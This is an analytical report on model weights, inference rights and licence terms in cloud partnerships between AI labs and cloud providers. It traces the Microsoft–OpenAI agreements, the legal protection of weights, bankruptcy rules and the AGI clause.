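# Model weights and inference rights in cloud partnerships, and what they mean for an AI lab's independence

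## The rights in a cloud partnership and who can hold them

A cloud partnership is a set of agreements between a lab, which trains its own frontier AI models, and a company that rents out computing power on a very large scale. The cloud company supplies chips and data centres. It often also invests in the lab, and in return it may receive rights over the lab's models, such as permission to build them into its own products or to sell access to them. Labs enter these deals because training models is expensive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the lab Anthropic, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, cites his remark.

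Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. Amazon became an investor and strategic partner in February 2026, as OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Google's cloud also began offering OpenAI's models that October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the backers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with chips and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Microsoft sells Claude through its Azure cloud, and SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power. In a related arrangement, the licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's models and hires its leaders without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI.

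### Weights, inference and inference code

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. The weights determine what the model outputs, and the research organisation RAND describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a weights file is, in lay terms, a long series of entries such as "matrix 5 in layer 3 holds 0.1, 1.2". Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as a small file that lays out the architecture and a much larger one that contains the weights.

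Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. It requires the model's weights and inference code that suits the chips. Nvidia's widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so a company with weights and Nvidia-specific code would have to adapt that code before it could serve the model on chips designed by Google or Amazon. Weights and code are separate, so a contract can provide one without the other. When OpenAI (2025) announced revised terms with Microsoft, it listed the model architecture, the weights, the inference code and the code for fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) as separate items.

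Model weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single consumer disk. Once a copy exists elsewhere, the model's developer has no technical means of recalling it. Meta faced this problem in 2023 with Llama, its first widely circulated language model. Henderson and Lemley recount that the company sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

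Unlike model weights, chips are physical objects that someone has to make, house, cool, power and wire together by the thousands, and two customers cannot use the same chip at once. A lab cannot always buy the chips it needs. In January 2025, FTC staff noted that the AI chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for themselves were not for sale, and that developers could use them only through those companies' clouds. Access has since loosened a little. Anthropic now leases chips under a contract with the chip company Broadcom, according to its stock-market filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. It also plans to have its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

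A lab that hands over its weights may never be certain of getting them back, whereas a cloud company that lends out chips can reclaim them and rent them to someone else.

### Six positions that people often confuse

News reports tend to say a cloud company has "access" to a lab's model, but "access" can refer to several quite different legal and technical positions.

Ownership is the right to decide who may use the weights and on what terms. Possession means actually having a usable copy. A cloud company that stores encrypted weights on its disks does not possess them if only the lab controls the keys.

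A licence is a contractual permission to use technology that someone else owns. An exclusive licence also bars the owner from granting the same permission to others. In April 2026, the amendment in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* changed Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products from exclusive to non-exclusive.

Permission to run a model does not include permission to change it or learn from it. A licence can grant these rights separately. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, and the licences typically let users download, deploy and modify them, but some forbid using the model or its outputs to train a competitor, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses. The restriction on outputs matters even to a partner that has no copy of the weights, because a company can train a new model on an existing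 model's answers, a technique known as distillation. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

The right to sell access to a model is also separate. Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's model catalogue offer other firms' models to cloud customers. The cloud company hosts these models, meaning it runs them on its own machines, but hosting does not by itself entitle it to use the weights for its own purposes. Supplying computing power gives the supplier no claim on the model, though it may give the supplier the most immediate leverage over the lab.

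| Position | Usual holder | What the holder can do if the other side stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the weights | The lab | Refuse further licences, sue over misuse and take the model to another supplier. It cannot run the model without chips or recall a copy already delivered. |
| Possession of a usable copy | The lab, and in some deals the partner | Run, study or alter that version, given suitable code and chips. Without permission, it risks a lawsuit for breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. |
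| Licence to run the model in one's own products | The partner | Keep those products working for as long as the licence lasts, if it also has a copy. Without a copy, it must go to court to make the lab deliver. |
| Licence to modify the model or train from it | The partner, in some deals | Improve the version it has, or build a successor, without the lab's help. With a permission that covers outputs alone, it can use only those it has already collected. |
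| Right to sell access | The partner | Claim damages or ask a court to enforce the agreement. It can go on selling only if it has a working copy and the contract lets it continue. |
| Supply of computing power | The cloud partner | Delay, reduce or end the supply, within the contract's notice terms or in breach of them. It gains no right to use the model. |

These rights matter most in combination. A partner with a copy of the weights, the inference code, a long licence and its own data centres could keep running the model for some time after a complete break with the lab. Without the copy, the same partner would have a legal claim, which may be worth a great deal of money but would not let it keep serving customers immediately after the break.

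A partner's copy of a model's weights loses value each time the lab or a competitor releases something better, unless the contract also covers later models or the partner can improve its copy. Computing power does not become outdated for the lab in the same way, because the lab needs it every day to serve customers and again to develop each new model.

### What the law protects

It is unclear what a lab legally owns when it owns a set of weights. Henderson and Lemley, of Princeton and Stanford, think US copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised creative control over the work. In training, people choose the data and the methods, but an algorithm sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look much like these because they are numbers used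 to turn inputs into outputs.

There is also a serious argument that copyright covers weights. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though hardly anyone can read it, and a person who takes a weights file copies it just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mechanically translated from code a programmer wrote by hand, and weights are not. They also doubt that a lab could claim its weights as a compilation of the training data, since labs don't own most of that data and gather much of it automatically. A lab might instead claim that its model stores text the lab itself wrote, but it would then be making the same argument that authors and publishers make against AI companies in court.

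*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported in August that there was still no settled precedent on this question, though it leaned toward Henderson and Lemley's view.

Practising lawyers now mostly rely on trade secrecy to protect model weights. For the United States, Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) places human-written code under copyright and weights under trade secrecy. Dreyfus (2026), writing from France, finds that a trained model fits no traditional category of intellectual property and calls trade secret law the most coherent tool available. Courts have not settled whether AI models qualify as trade secrets, and Baake (2026) notes in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a 'Goldilocks' Problem* that judges increasingly have to decide the question.

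Trade secrecy protects valuable information only while its owner takes sensible steps to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements. Each partner that receives a copy of the weights adds another way the secret could leak. Even then, a rival may lawfully buy a public product and study how it works, as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains. It is unclear whether querying a model through its public interface and training on the answers counts as the same kind of study.

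That leaves contract, which The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls the last real line of defence. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not bind a third party that obtains leaked weights. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying material that copyright leaves free. Henderson and Lemley raise these doubts mainly about the standard terms that labs attach to products for the public. The doubts probably apply less to an agreement that two large companies negotiated line by line, with confidentiality duties and payment on both sides. But if the wording of such an agreement leaves gaps, there is no clear copyright to fall back on.

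This is why possession and drafting matter so much here. Suppose a partner has the weights and a licence that the lab cannot cancel before a fixed date. The lab has nothing to sue over, because the partner's use is authorised. Suppose instead that the lab may cancel if the partner breaks the agreement. Now the lab has to prove the breach and persuade a judge to order the partner to stop, and until the order arrives the partner's copy keeps running. A few clauses decide most of what happens after a quarrel:

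- how long the licence lasts, and who may end it
- whether it covers models the lab has not yet built
- which uses it permits, and whether the partner may pass the rights on
- whether the lab must hand over the weights or only provide a service

### Formal authority and practical control

Formal authority is the right to decide, granted by a company's charter, its shareholders or a contract. In an AI lab, the board of directors holds most of it. Practical control is the power to determine what happens. The same party often holds both, but a cloud partnership can divide them between different parties.

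Anthropic gives its partners little formal authority. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a trust of financially disinterested members with the authority to elect a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one. These arrangements alone might suggest that Amazon and Google have almost no say in what Anthropic does.

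If a lab's board decides a model is dangerous and orders its withdrawal, staff can switch it off on the lab's own service within minutes. But if a partner runs its own copy of the model under a licence that gives the lab no power of recall, the board's order does not apply to that copy. Similarly, if the board votes to train a larger model and the cloud company declines to provide the extra chips, the training does not start.

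Practical control can also favour the lab. A partner's broad contractual rights may be of little use if the lab has several suppliers and a newer model that the contract does not cover.

A cloud company can also have influence without a vote or a veto. Some agreements require the AI lab to consult the cloud company or give it advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI's board meetings until 2024. FTC staff cautioned that companies differ in how far they use such rights.

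### How anyone knows the terms

Most of these contracts are secret. Public knowledge of them comes from five kinds of source, each with its own blind spots.

Company announcements are the quickest sources to read and the most selective. OpenAI used eleven bullet points to summarise the changes in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, and none of them covers what either company may do if the other breaks the agreement.

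Securities filings are more dependable, because companies are legally liable for misleading investors, but they are incomplete. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its S-1 and, by Rijo's account, blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Rijo's inventory includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon's cloud arm, Broadcom and Google, but no separate licence or hosting agreement for Claude. Filings by the other party sometimes fill a gap. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the companies selling computing power to Anthropic disclose some of those deals in their own accounts, though the largest never appear as a separate line.

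The FTC can demand documents that are not public, and for its study it obtained them from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The law required its staff to protect the companies' secrets, so many of their findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. The documents run only to September 2024.

Court exhibits can include emails and agreements that neither company wanted to publish, but only if they are relevant to the dispute. Press reports often come first, and they often rely on unnamed people who have seen or heard about a contract, so readers can rarely use them to check the wording of a clause.

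## The licence to weights and code: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is among the best-documented agreements of its kind, but the contract is not public. The two companies have published summaries of most versions since 2019. Elon Musk's lawsuit against both, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, added to the public record internal memos, emails and testimony from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

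Microsoft and OpenAI use "intellectual property" (IP) as a general term for whatever Microsoft may use, from finished models to research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

| Version | What Microsoft could use | Exclusivity | End date | What OpenAI received |
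|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Technology short of AGI, under a commercial licence | "Preferred partner" for commercialisation; exclusive cloud supplier | Not public | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion |
| September 2020 | GPT-3, in Microsoft's own products and services | Exclusive, though OpenAI kept selling access | Not public | Not public |
| January 2023 | OpenAI's technology and know-how, for commercial products | Exclusive, though OpenAI could also commercialise it | Apparently 2030 | $10 billion |
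| January 2025 | OpenAI's IP, including models and infrastructure, in products such as Copilot | Only Azure offered OpenAI's developer interface | 2030 | Permission to build more computing capacity outside Microsoft |
| 28 October 2025 | Models and products, including those after AGI; research methods on separate terms; no consumer hardware | Exclusive until AGI | 2032 for models and products; 2030 at the latest for research methods | Consent to its restructuring, and more freedom to choose suppliers and partners |
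| 27 April 2026 | Models and products | Non-exclusive | 2032 | Freedom to sell every product on any cloud, and a cap on what it pays Microsoft |

### From preferred partner to exclusive licensee

The public terms of the 2019 deal looked modest. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising new AI technologies, and that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. OpenAI said it needed capital for computing power but did not want to build a product, because that would change its focus. Instead, it planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. If so, OpenAI would decide for each model what Microsoft received.

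The documents from Musk's lawsuit suggest a firmer arrangement. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of them, reported that Microsoft's $1 billion bought a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, Microsoft also had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. Brockman and the documents could both be right, since a contract can set general licence terms and let the lab choose which models they apply to. The licence itself would settle the matter, but GeekWire describes the released material as emails, messages, slide decks, reports and deposition transcripts, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

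In September 2020, OpenAI licensed its language model GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's "own products and services" (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI announced this licence separately and for one named model, which fits Brockman's account. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but said in the same post that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 through its own API, which lets outside developers send requests to a model and receive its answers. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that it was odd for OpenAI to keep offering a model it had licensed exclusively to Microsoft.

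In strict legal usage, an exclusive licence bars even the owner from using the work, while a "sole" licence leaves the owner free to use it. Microsoft's licence was closer to a sole one. API customers received only GPT-3's outputs, so Microsoft seems to have been the only outside company allowed to take the model itself and build it into products. Musk complained at the time that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". By GeekWire's account, Microsoft executives met the next month and discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab.

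In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in OpenAI, but it did not disclose the deal until January 2023. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that the 2019, 2021 and 2023 investments each had a technology component as well as a financial one. How the 2021 deal changed the licence is not public.

More is public about Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for its own researchers and one for OpenAI. It was therefore "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", he said, according to GeekWire, and he wanted to be sure of access to the results. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computers around Microsoft's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft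 ended up with most of the power in that market.

The resulting terms gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, while OpenAI kept the right to do the same. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later as many as one for every ten OpenAI employees. This right probably matters more than the press coverage suggests. Weights and inference code let a company run a model, but engineers who have worked beside its developers are much better able to improve it or build the next one.

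Accounts of the trial conflict on whether Microsoft's rights covered AGI before the 2025 restructuring. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer described the 2023 access as already including AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports that the early agreements stopped at AGI and that the restructuring added rights beyond it. The companies wrote in their October 2025 announcement that Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI, which supports Piedmont Exedra's account.

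Nadella told jurors that all of this amounted to broad access to technology, not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). That fairly describes the licence, but not Microsoft's approval rights over major decisions. However, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had never turned down a request for approval, GeekWire reported.

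In January 2025 Microsoft said it had rights to OpenAI's IP, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products like its Copilot assistant. The contract ran through 2030. The word "infrastructure" suggests that the licence covered inference code as well as weights. In exchange, Microsoft let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, and replaced its own exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to take the business before OpenAI gave it to anyone else.

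### Windsurf and the reach of the licence

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology complicated OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a start-up with an AI-assisted code editor, in 2025. OpenAI agreed to the $3 billion deal that May, according to Bloomberg. The licence would have given Microsoft, which sells the competing GitHub Copilot, access to Windsurf's technology once OpenAI owned the company. OpenAI did not want that, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Data Phoenix summarised.

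OpenAI asked Microsoft for an exception for Windsurf, but Microsoft refused, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. Microsoft had granted one for io, the hardware start-up of the designer Jony Ive, because it had no plans to make AI devices for consumers. Windsurf's executives had objected to sharing information about their product with Microsoft. On 11 July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the exclusivity period for the purchase had expired. Google then made a $2.4 billion deal to hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues and license its technology.

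The spokesperson confirmed that the period had expired but did not say why the deal had failed. The evidence that Microsoft refused comes from press reports, and *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* gives Microsoft's access to Windsurf's IP as only part of the cause. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* reports that the two companies were also quarrelling about much else, including OpenAI's restructuring and Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing resources, and that OpenAI executives were considering accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

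Still, the accounts agree that the licence would have covered Windsurf's technology, even though OpenAI had not developed it. Microsoft could therefore affect the purchase without having a vote on it. Windsurf was worth less to OpenAI than to a buyer without such a partner, because OpenAI would have paid $3 billion for a coding tool whose technology also went to Microsoft, a direct competitor. OpenAI's board could have accepted those terms, but it could not remove them without Microsoft's agreement.

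In October 2025 the companies excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, generalising the earlier concession over io. They announced no exclusion for coding tools, so a similar purchase today might well run into the same difficulty.

### Reading the October 2025 text

Microsoft and OpenAI made the October agreement when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products by two years, through 2032. It covered research separately, in a passage that is easy to misread.

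OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft keeps its rights to those methods through 2030 or until an expert panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. The announcement says research IP "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" or IP related to data centre hardware and software.

Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights. Its rights to research IP end early, but the announcement excludes the weights from that category, so the early end date does not apply to them. The same sentence continues, "and Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights", and any summary that drops those words reverses the meaning. Without them, a reader may well conclude that Microsoft has no right to the weights, because the passage looks like a list of things OpenAI is holding back. The next bullet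 point does hold something back, since it excludes Microsoft from consumer hardware. The Decoder correctly described architectures and weights at the time as exceptions to which Microsoft still has rights.

Item by item, the October terms look like this:

| Item | Microsoft's rights last until |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of models OpenAI releases | The end of 2032 |
| Inference code and fine-tuning code | No separate date given; most naturally the end of 2032, as for models |
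| Data centre hardware and software IP | No date given |
| Confidential research methods | The end of 2030, or verified AGI if sooner |
| Models meant only for research or internal use | The end of 2030, or verified AGI if sooner |
| Consumer hardware | No rights |

OpenAI cited models for internal use as an example of research IP, so a model that it trains and never releases falls under the earlier date. Labs now keep some of their strongest models in-house and use them to do research. From 2031, these terms would let OpenAI withhold such a model from Microsoft by not releasing it. Until then, on a plain reading, Microsoft has rights even to unreleased models. The companies have not said whether or how soon OpenAI must hand those models over.

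Microsoft's licence probably lets it train models with OpenAI's IP as well as run the models it receives. Before the October agreement, The Decoder noted, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own until 2030. The agreement lifted that bar, but if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems behind the leading models of the day. Such limits would be pointless if the licence forbade Microsoft to build models with OpenAI's IP at all. If Microsoft can train from what it receives, its copies of the weights would stay useful for longer, because it could keep improving them after OpenAI had stopped helping.

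In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI also committed to buying a very large amount of Azure services. OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. OpenAI had needed permission to publish those weights, which shows how far the earlier terms had constrained it.

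Most important for OpenAI, Microsoft backed the restructuring. Wetter confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered a change of this kind, so OpenAI's board needed its licensee's consent to change the company's corporate form. It seems reasonable to see the two extra years on Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models as part of what Microsoft received in return.

### What Microsoft gave up in April 2026

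Microsoft's exclusivity came under strain four months later. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI reassured readers in a joint statement that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license". Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Any stateless calls that resulted from a collaboration between OpenAI and Amazon would also run on Azure.

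This distinction was a fine one, and the products it covered were changing quickly. Directions on Microsoft says that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On 27 April the companies dropped exclusivity. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032, and OpenAI may serve all its products to customers on any cloud. The 2032 date was already in the October version, although some press reports, including GeekWire's, say the licence was extended to 2032 in April.

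Without exclusivity, Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI's technology from competitors. Before April, a company that wanted OpenAI's models through an ordinary API had to get them from Azure or from OpenAI's own service, which ran on Azure, and Amazon and Google had to compete for cloud customers without them. OpenAI can now also turn to other cloud providers, which weakens Microsoft's bargaining position in any later negotiation. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent on the news, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly.

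Microsoft kept its own licence to use the models after the April changes, so Copilot can still run on them in 2031 even if Amazon sells them too. For a company worried about depending on a single lab, a long-lasting right to run that lab's models was always better protection than an exclusive right to them. OpenAI's products will still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap. The Information put that cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

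The companies did not mention research IP, weights or inference code in April. They called the new agreement an amendment, which suggests that any terms they did not change still apply, and a licence to models probably includes the weights. But neither company has confirmed that October's division between research IP and everything else remains fully in force.

If Microsoft and OpenAI fell out, Microsoft could keep running the OpenAI models it already has, provided it holds usable copies. In February the companies referred to Microsoft's "access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products", and Nadella said publicly in November 2023 that Microsoft had the rights and the capability to continue alone. Neither statement describes how Microsoft stores the weights. If OpenAI refused to deliver its next model, Microsoft would have to go to court, and its existing copies would become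 outdated while it waited.

OpenAI's board could license the same models to Microsoft's competitors and decide which models to build and when to release them. No published term lets the board withdraw Microsoft's licence at will before the end of 2032. The contract presumably lets either side terminate if the other commits a serious breach, as most licences do, but neither company has disclosed what would count as a serious breach.

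The terms announced in April 2026 appear to be the current ones. On 28 July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the two companies had "revised their partnership again". However, each contractual change he lists, from the non-exclusive licence to the cap on OpenAI's payments, was in the April announcement, so he appears to have been describing that amendment rather than a new one.

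### Whether the licence could outlast OpenAI

Microsoft's licence has six years to run, and OpenAI may fail or lose its independence before it ends. Failure looks remote, since Luciano-Adams reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Companies still write licences to cover failure and takeover, and US law supplies default rules where a licence does not.

A company that goes bankrupt in the United States may "reject" contracts under which both sides still have duties. It stops performing, and the other party can claim damages but often recovers only a fraction of them. In 1985 a federal appeals court held in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* that when a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence, the company holding that licence loses the right to use the technology. This alarmed businesses that had built products on licensed technology, and in 1988 Congress responded by adding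 section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

Under Section 365(n), the licensee can either treat the licence as terminated and claim damages, or keep its rights as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy. It can keep them for the rest of the contract and any extension the contract entitles it to, but it must continue paying royalties and cannot deduct from them what the bankrupt company owes it. It can also enforce an exclusivity clause, but it cannot make the bankrupt company perform its other duties, such as maintaining the software or supplying improvements.

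In OpenAI's case, the section would probably let Microsoft keep using, until the end of 2032, every model that existed on the day of the filing. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share in April, so it may have little left to pay for this use unless the contract contains some other royalty. Models that OpenAI or a buyer trained after the filing would probably fall outside the protected rights, even though the licence now covers future models.

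The section may not cover model weights. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, patents and copyrighted works, among other things, but Congress wrote it long before anyone licensed weights. Since copyright in weights is doubtful, Microsoft would most likely have to rely on their status as trade secrets. If that failed, it could turn to *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court ruled that rejecting a contract counts as breaking it and does not cancel rights already granted. The case concerned a trademark licence, but the Court's reasoning was general enough that a licensee of weights could invoke it too.

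Possession of the weights and code matters in bankruptcy as much as in an ordinary dispute. If the licensee asks, the bankrupt company must hand over the licensed technology, including any physical or digital embodiment of it, but only to the extent the contract provides. Software customers often arrange for an independent company to hold the source code in escrow and release it if the supplier fails. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft has a contractual right to delivery of the weights or any escrow arrangement for them. If Microsoft already has working copies and the code to run them, this hardly matters for existing models.

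If another company took over OpenAI by buying its shares, OpenAI would remain the same party to the contract, and Microsoft's licence would normally continue. If the buyer took only the models, it would generally take any patents or copyrights subject to existing licences, though the law on trade secrets is less settled. Contracts often override these defaults with change-of-control terms. For example, a licensor might insist that the licence end if a competitor buys the licensee, and a licensee might insist that any buyer of the technology take on the licensor's duties.

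Neither company has disclosed such terms for this deal, or said whether the licence would extend to the technology of a company that bought OpenAI. The Windsurf deal raised a similar question, with OpenAI as the prospective buyer. A large company considering a purchase of OpenAI would want to know whether Microsoft could then claim rights to models the buyer had developed itself. That would depend on how the contract defines "OpenAI IP".

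Microsoft may also have a say in whether a takeover happens. Under the 2019 terms, major decisions, including mergers and dissolution, needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. After the restructuring, it holds about 27 percent of the new corporation. The companies have not announced whether its approval rights carried over.

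A court could also end the licence. TechSpot reported that Musk asked for a judgment voiding it, arguing that OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charitable mission to enrich themselves. The trial did not break up the partnership. In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, four months after Nadella testified, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

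## The AGI clause: making a partner's rights depend on a technical milestone

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now runs to a fixed date. For most of the partnership, it was also limited to technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached that point.

### How the original clause worked

OpenAI limited the licence to pre-AGI technology from the start, in 2019. That year's agreement became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

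That wording comes almost unchanged from the Charter, the statement of principles OpenAI published in April 2018, except that the contract refers to a single system rather than "systems". The difference could matter if OpenAI reached this level with a collection of specialised models, none of which could do most jobs alone.

Under the clause, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent, six people in 2023 according to VentureBeat, would decide whether a system OpenAI had built was AGI. If they decided it was, OpenAI wrote on its website, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI did not mention any outside body that had to agree.

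OpenAI excluded only "such a system", meaning the AGI itself, from Microsoft's commercial rights. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept GPT-4 and every other earlier model. Press accounts often describe a larger loss than this wording supports. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void".

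Losing the AGI system would still have hurt Microsoft badly. By 2025 its contract also barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. A declaration of AGI in 2027 would have left Microsoft without OpenAI's most valuable system and, for about three years, without the right to build a substitute.

### The $100 billion test

The companies added a financial test in 2023, alongside Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under this agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, those profits total about $100 billion.

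OpenAI capped investors' returns at the time, so the financial test probably existed to protect Microsoft's chance of earning the full capped return. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the finance columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI's board builds a superintelligence, pays investors their capped return and says "bye". Without the test, the board could have ended Microsoft's rights long before OpenAI was able to pay.

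A later report by The Information, which The Decoder summarised in June 2025, called this standard "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board would judge whether the company's AI could produce the required profits, even if it had not yet earned them. In 2023 the requirement was $92 billion for Microsoft alone, and it had since risen. But Microsoft had to approve the method the board used, so the board could no longer decide alone.

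OpenAI could easily have AGI by the Charter's definition but fail the profit test. Suppose it builds a system that does most paid work better than people, and three competitors release equally good ones within months. Prices would fall toward the cost of running the systems, and OpenAI might never make the $100 billion the test requires from its own.

Now suppose OpenAI has a much narrower product, such as a coding assistant, that can earn $10 billion in profit a year. After ten years it would have made $100 billion, which would pass the profit test if the test adds up profits over time, as the phrase "total profits" suggests. But it would not be AGI in the Charter's sense, because it could not do most jobs.

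Published accounts differ on how the tests were related. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the system has to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate the profits. On that account, neither of these imagined systems would have affected Microsoft's rights. The June 2025 summary describes the profit test as an expansion of the original clause that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights. This suggests that the profit test was a separate trigger with a milder result.

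A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, the 2023 agreement had already greatly weakened the clause, even though OpenAI's website still described AGI as excluded. Fortune (2024) quoted that description as late as July 2024.

### Whether the board could have used it

According to The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to develop AGI, and the clause let it sell rights to its earlier models while leaving the non-profit board free to decide who would use the last and most powerful one. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* makes a broader case for such safeguards. When OpenAI turned to investors in 2019 because donations could not cover its costs, it promised that its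 charitable mission would come before their financial interests. The letter presents the non-profit's control as the means of keeping that promise.

The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power without the board invoking it. In mid-2025 Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring, partly because it wanted the clause removed, which strongly suggests that it thought the clause mattered. OpenAI was refusing to remove it, and the companies discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold.

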